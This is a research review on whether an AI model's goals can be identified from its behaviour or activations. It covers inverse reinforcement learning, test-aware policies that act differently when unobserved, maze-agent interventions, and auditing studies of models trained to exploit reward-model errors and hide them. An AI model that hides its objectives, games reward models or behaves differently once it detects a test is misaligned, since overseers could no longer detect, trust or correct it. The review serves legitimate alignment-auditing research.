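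Joselowitz and colleagues knew in advance that they were looking for toxicity, but they still couldn't find a unique reward. Eight of the rewards they recovered from the smaller model performed similarly but assigned different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text, which is the same ambiguity as whether someone dislikes the right room or likes the left one. They see this as a strength because engineers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. That is reasonable when training a new model, but it doesn't show which reward, if any, describes the original model.

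Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that requiring a larger margin between the two scores in these pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But any reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet this requirement if we multiply it by a large enough number, because its margins grow by the same factor. In the margin-based version of the theorem, the requirement therefore rules out mainly rewards that are too small in scale, and few that express different preferences.

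In practice, the method did produce more useful rewards. Models trained on them gave toxic outputs about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. It is less clear whether the rewards were closer to the true reward, which the researchers measured with a STARC distance. The version that finds its own difficult pairs was the best at classifying text, and the researchers write that it also came closest to the true reward. But their figures show that it was further away than standard IRL, with distances of 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the underlying IRL method, compared with 0.71 and 0.69. Only the versions that used the true toxicity labels to find difficult pairs came closer than standard IRL, at 0.63 and 0.67.

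*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the probability of preferring one output to another rises with the difference in their rewards. They split the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the prior for the next. The average inferred reward correctly ranked 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. When they used a helpfulness score as the true reward, the average inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly for both models.

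Bou and colleagues treat a narrower distribution as evidence that the ambiguity has shrunk. Five rounds made the distribution much narrower than a single round did, but the share of correctly ranked pairs was about the same, at 75% and 76%. The narrowing could also be partly a product of the method, which approximates the distribution by treating the weights as independent. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, an exact calculation would leave their difference as uncertain as it was at the start. The approximation can narrow the distributions of both weights, which makes their difference look better known than it is.

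The distribution was still useful. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The spread of the distribution also helped identify prompts to which the researchers had added irrelevant keywords. An auditor could use the spread as a warning that the inferred reward may be unreliable for a particular input.

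A method can recover the training reward without recovering a goal that the model holds. These studies judge an inferred reward mainly by how well it matches or replaces the one used in training. In CoinRun, a method that always answered "the coin" would match the training reward perfectly, even though the agent ran past the coin. Comparing outputs from before and after training shows only what training changed, so it can miss any goal that the model already had. Training may also have made certain words less likely without giving the model a goal of avoiding toxicity, and the same inferred reward could fit the outputs in either case.

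### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between descriptions of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models many such questions and gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. It found that larger models made more coherent choices. If the utilities fit a model's choices well, that shows its answers are consistent, but not that it would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

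A common criticism is that the answers change with the wording and format of the question, in which case the utilities partly reflect the questionnaire. In an extreme example, Mishra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to pick option A, then gave it a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was listed as A, and never when it was listed as B. Researchers who used only the first layout would infer a strong preference for harm. Using both layouts equally often would give an average of 42%, which suggests near indifference. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the model was mostly responding to position. Before this training, the model almost never chose the harmful option in either layout, so the experiment shows that position can mislead researchers but doesn't measure how often that happens.

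Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, randomised the order of the options and tested the effect of changing the instructions. In one of their scenarios, someone has tasted a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and must choose among eight remarks. The researchers assume that the probability of a remark u is proportional to

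exp(α[w₁I(u) + w₂S(u) + w₃P(u)]).

I is how well the remark conveys the speaker's true opinion, S is how good it makes the listener feel, and P is how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe the trade-off between these aims, and α describes how reliably the speaker picks the best remark.

When Murthy and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or kind, the fitted weights changed in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. People also speak differently when asked to be kind, so the weights can still be meaningful, but they describe a model under a particular instruction rather than a fixed set of values. The weights had an average squared error of 0.03 on new data, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, so they have some predictive value. However, the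 fitting procedure always returns a weight for each of the three aims, even if something else determines the model's choices.

### Models that can detect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in the same way whether or not someone is evaluating it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what tests can establish without that assumption. The theorem has three premises:

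- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible policies include some that respond to signs of being evaluated.
- Two of the possible policies behave identically in all the tested interactions and differ in some untested ones.

If two policies produce the same results in a set of interactions, no behavioural test confined to those interactions can tell them apart. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a model's policy is one of those that comply under test, some of which may behave differently elsewhere.

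The theorem depends mainly on its third premise, which already supplies two policies that the tests can't distinguish. It doesn't establish that any particular model follows the worse policy, so Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. If a model can detect that it is being tested, the third premise becomes more plausible. The usual remedy of adding test cases also becomes less effective, and it doesn't help if every new case carries the same signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro also shows that a small language model's compliance can depend on such signs.

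For example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. In every test the bridge has visible guardrails, but in deployment only half the bridges do. One possible agent always crosses carefully. Another crosses carefully when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. A third relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. All three pass every test, so the tests can't distinguish a fragile skill from a policy of behaving differently when unobserved.

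Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Let Z be everything the agent observes, and let R record whether it is in a test or in deployment, with each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is zero if the two settings look the same and about 0.69 if the agent can always tell them apart. The probability of any action can then differ between the two settings by at most

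√(2 × I(Z; R)).

In the guardrail example, I(Z; R) is about 0.22, so the limit is about 0.66. The actual difference for the agent that takes the shortcut is 0.5, because it does so half the time in deployment and never in tests.

### What behaviour can rule out

These results show that a finite amount of behaviour cannot identify a single goal without further assumptions. Evaluators can still disprove particular goals. An agent that ran past the coin when it could easily have taken it was probably not trying to get it. But this conclusion assumes that the agent was competent, since it might have been pursuing the coin but failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place. More generally, if the observer makes no assumptions about how the agent turns goals into actions, no behaviour rules out any goal.

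Researchers can test for competence separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes checking that agents with low scores are still good at pursuing the substitute goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test, which compares the probability of the observed path if the agent is pursuing some goal from a list with its probability if the agent is following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal if it reliably went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The result depends on which goals are on the list and their prior probabilities, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A high probability means that some goal predicts the path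 well, which is weaker evidence than finding that the agent uses that goal internally to choose its actions.

Tests can also put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves in conditions like those tested. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases produce no violations, evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate in such cases is below about 0.3%. Santos-Grueiro's limit can extend this bound to deployment only if deployment looks almost identical to testing. Guaranteeing that the rate is at most one percentage point higher in deployment would require I(Z; R) to be no more than 0.00005. Bellot and colleagues' bounds can cover specified new conditions that look quite different, but only if the observer already knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

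## What a model's internals can show about its goal

A model's activations may show which of two goals guides it, even when both goals predict the same behaviour in every test that evaluators can run. But philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to have a goal, and the answer determines what researchers need to find.

### What it could mean to have a goal

On one view, a system has a goal if assuming that goal is the best way to predict what the system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as one level of explanation, useful when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or design.

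The main argument for this view is that we already attribute goals this way. We say a mouse wants the cheese because it keeps heading there, without examining its brain, and the attribution is justified if it predicts the mouse's next turn. Researchers can also turn the view into a measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that scores how well an agent's decisions fit the hypothesis that it is optimising a particular utility function. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the single best step gets the highest.

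The score can mislead when the mouse's choices don't affect the outcome. If every route ends in a black hole, wandering at random is an optimal way to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, by their measure, an agent can't be directed towards something it can't affect, but whether this result covers the black hole case depends on how one formalises the situation. The score can also mislead when a mouse wants the cheese but is bad at mazes. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure an agent's abilities first, then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

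A more demanding view requires an internal state that represents the outcome and the system uses to select its actions. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists conditions that philosophers have proposed for desires of this kind. The state must represent something, have effects, and dispose the system to act in ways that would bring about what it represents if the system's beliefs were correct.

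This view distinguishes an agent that represents a destination from one that has a large table of habits, even if the two always behave alike. Changing the represented destination should change every move that depends on it, and the new moves should together lead to the new destination, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one move. The view also explains why predictions based on a goal succeed, which gives us a reason to expect them to succeed in other situations.

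Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement describes how well a system fits a chosen model, and that several descriptions of the same system can be equally valid. They point out that a mouse looking for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and that one can always add more detail. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. A mouse that only looks for something yellow can be searching for cheese even if nothing inside it represents cheese. Different systems can also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so there may be no common internal sign to look for.

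Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the weights to a classifier, which couldn't tell which task a network had learned. But the weights do contain that information, because running a network on examples of both tasks would show which one it learned. The experiment shows only that the classifier failed to extract it, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's limitations may be the reason.

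Their point about detail is harder to answer, because "the mouse wants cheese" is vague. But many questions about the mouse still have definite answers, such as whether it heads for the cheese or the corner when they are in different places, and whether editing a particular activation changes its route. Someone who denies that there are facts about goals can accept all these answers, and they may be enough for predicting and controlling a model.

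### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Suppose that some activations in a maze-running agent track the position of the cheese. An agent needs this information whether it seeks the cheese, avoids it or uses it as a landmark, so only its behaviour, not these activations, shows which of these it does.

Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence generally has this weakness, because rival interpretations of a state often differ only in how the state works across contexts. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. Someone packing for a picnic may act as if it will rain without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence, whereas what people accept also depends on what is at stake. A classifier that reads "treated as true" from a model's activations could be detecting either. To find out which, researchers would have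 to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

The same measurement can also fit two accounts of whether a model has intentions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find activations for the word it plans to end on, but a word it doesn't choose can also influence the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment typical of an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and let it shape how they carry out their first plan.

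Observing behaviour can also help researchers find internal mechanisms. Biologists studying weakly electric fish used to apply electrical signals to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such broad signals resemble communication from other fish, while prey produce signals that reach only a small part of the body. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed in earlier experiments.

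Friedman and Duede go on to recommend that researchers start from behaviour in varied contexts and largely set aside the question of whether language models have mental states. That is reasonable for many practical purposes, but behaviour alone can't break ties between hypotheses that agree on every available test. Their argument is more convincing as a case for using both kinds of evidence. Someone who claims that a network represents a goal should then be able to show that:

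- the goal can be decoded from the activations, and decoded better than from an untrained network;
- changing the representation redirects the model's actions coherently towards a new target, instead of just disrupting them;
- the effect holds in situations other than the ones where researchers found the representation;
- rival goals fail the same tests.

### Moving the target in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. They took one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five area at the top right, and studied what it did when the cheese could be anywhere.

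The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent. They concluded that it pursues different goals in different circumstances.

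About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels whose high values matched the cheese's position. They then replaced these channels' values with those from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by encoding the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

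In one experiment, setting just one of 32,768 activations, a point in channel 55, to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers measured the effect as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target, so that long paths weren't penalised for their length. In 13-by-13 mazes, this score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese scored higher, so other parts of the network must also track it. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

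These results do well on most of the list. Researchers can read the cheese's position from the channels, editing it produces a sensible sequence of moves, and the effect appears in many mazes, although not for every target. It is less clear that the channels represent a desire. They may instead represent a belief about where the cheese is, since an agent that wanted cheese would also walk to the wrong place if it had false information about the cheese's location. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, which made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Often it acted as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference had no effect, although strengthening a desire should have made the agent keener.

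So the channels seem to hold the agent's information about where the cheese is, but the edits don't show what makes cheese attractive to the agent, or that cheese is its goal. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, an agent that seeks yellow things would pass all the same tests.

A goal may not have its own channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work to mazes with several targets. It reports that the network selects among them mainly through spatial gating and didn't develop specialised channels for this. In this gating, strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become more positive as the agent collects the objects.

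### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for similar evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text grid showing walls, its position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so the researchers knew its intended goal.

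They trained classifiers to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network got about 70% of squares right overall and 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear classifier got 39%. The neural network found 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess at the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. The activations therefore contain an approximate map of the grid. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

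The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map by working out the best moves on the decoded map and comparing them with what the model did. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The figure was 88% on fairly open grids and 37% in mazes. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate maps and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

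That conclusion is plausible, but the percentage probably overstates the evidence for it. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so a map with a small error can make a wrong move look right by chance. Comparing the decoded maps with maps with random errors of the same size would show how often this happens. The classifier also makes its own mistakes. Overall, the model's moves were optimal about 87% of the time on the real grid and 82.5% of the time on the decoded map. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. If the model had relied on a map as inaccurate as the decoded one, its moves should not have fitted the real grid so well.

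The researchers could also read some of the model's plans from its activations. A classifier predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time using activations from just after reasoning, compared with 42% using activations from before reasoning. Longer plans were slightly easier to read before reasoning. The classifier got the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

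Changing the representation was much harder than reading it. The researchers made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, with no move optimal in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the positions that describe the grid or at the one just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid as input, and replacing them just before the answer may just copy the chosen move. Neither result shows where the model represents its goal, or whether it has a separate representation of one.

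The study therefore offers good evidence that the model encodes roughly where the goal square is, and weaker evidence that it uses this information to choose moves. A model told to avoid the square would also need its location. The behavioural tests are more informative about whether reaching the square is the model's goal. The model reached it reliably on easy grids, and rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when the grid contained a useless key, 75% of the model's suboptimal moves were towards the key.

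### Audits of planted objectives

In most studies of this kind, nobody knows the model's actual goal, and experiments with CoinRun showed that we can't assume it matches the training reward. One way to address this is to give a model a known objective and ask other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal what it was doing.

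The model began to exploit the other five errors too, although no training example had rewarded this. If it had learned only 47 habits, it would have had no reason to do so. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in its prompt, and did so more than when the article attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones outside its training. This definition is close to the intentional stance and doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally.

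By that standard, the evidence that the training worked is strong, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. The model may be trying to please reward models, or it may be acting the way it expects a model trained on their scores to act. Both hypotheses predict chocolate in the recipes. Researchers might be able to distinguish between them by telling the model about the preferences of a reward model that nobody has used for training.

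Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, they had to attribute its odd behaviour to errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | A sparse autoencoder feature |
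| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | 10 | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 70 | Failed |

The first team entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder features it activated. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models, and the training examples that activated it included the invented documents. The third team wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note on what not to mention, and let the model continue. After hundreds of attempts, they noticed repeated references to reward models and to a study from Oxford, which gave them terms to search for.

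All three successful teams found the invented documents, which were one in 10,000 of the texts they received. None of them had to locate the objective in the network. The third team never used the weights, and Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the first team's autoencoder. The four teams were too few, and too different in size and background, to rank the methods precisely, but access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the activations.

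A larger follow-up, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour was taught through either documents describing it or example conversations, and the models were trained not to confess by one of two methods, which gave 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

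The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools used an additional model to write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0% when these prompts were raw text for the investigated model to continue, 53.2% when they asked it to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when they supplied the beginning of its answer.

Tools that examined or changed activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. Steering the models towards honesty succeeded only 22.3% of the time, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

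The internal evidence could still be useful. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts through conversation and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But tools that used only prompts succeeded 15 times. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to programming problems, but the investigator did not work out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and a better investigator might learn more from the same clues.

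The researchers can calculate these percentages because the objective was planted, so they know which guess is right. In an ordinary audit, an investigator with ten guesses would have no known answer to check them against, and most of the ten could be wrong. Many of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than to goals. Finding that a model always flatters people doesn't show whether it does so to achieve something.

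Success in finding planted objectives may not carry over to goals that arise unplanned. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant objectives changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make those objectives unusually easy to find. Goals that develop over all of training might leave more diffuse traces, and no document would describe them. The way researchers plant a behaviour already makes a large difference to the success rate, which averaged 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

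The error could also be in the opposite direction, because both studies trained their models to hide what they were doing, and a model with an unplanned goal may not have that ability. For example, the CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level became obvious as soon as someone moved the coin.

### When the representation isn't unique

The maze network has at least 11 channels that track the cheese, and others that Mini and colleagues didn't identify. Two teams could therefore point to different channels and both be right. Channel 55 isn't the network's only representation of its target, but the network does use the cheese's position to choose its moves, whichever channels one examines. Likewise, when sparse autoencoders agree only on a plane, researchers can still test whether the plane as a whole represents the goal.

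Disagreement about content is a more serious problem, because unrestricted alignment maps fit any algorithm for the task, including algorithms built around different goals. The maze result largely avoids this objection, since its alignment map only rescales one grid to another, which leaves little room to fit a preferred answer. The decoded maps of the text grids are more vulnerable to it, because a linear classifier did much worse than the neural network.

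An edit can also succeed by activating a pathway that the intact network doesn't use. The researchers chose the high value in channel 55 because it worked well, and the network may never produce such a value by itself. Copying the channels from another maze partly avoids this problem, because the network does produce each of those values, although the combination may still be unnatural. The two experiments have different weaknesses, so they are more convincing together than either alone.

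Redundancy weakens negative findings most, because editing one layer may have no effect if other layers hold the same information. The 456 failed attempts on GPT-OSS-20B may illustrate this. Failing to find a goal is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds 22% of such behaviours and has no false positives. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 44%. With a method that finds 58% of them, it falls to about 30%.
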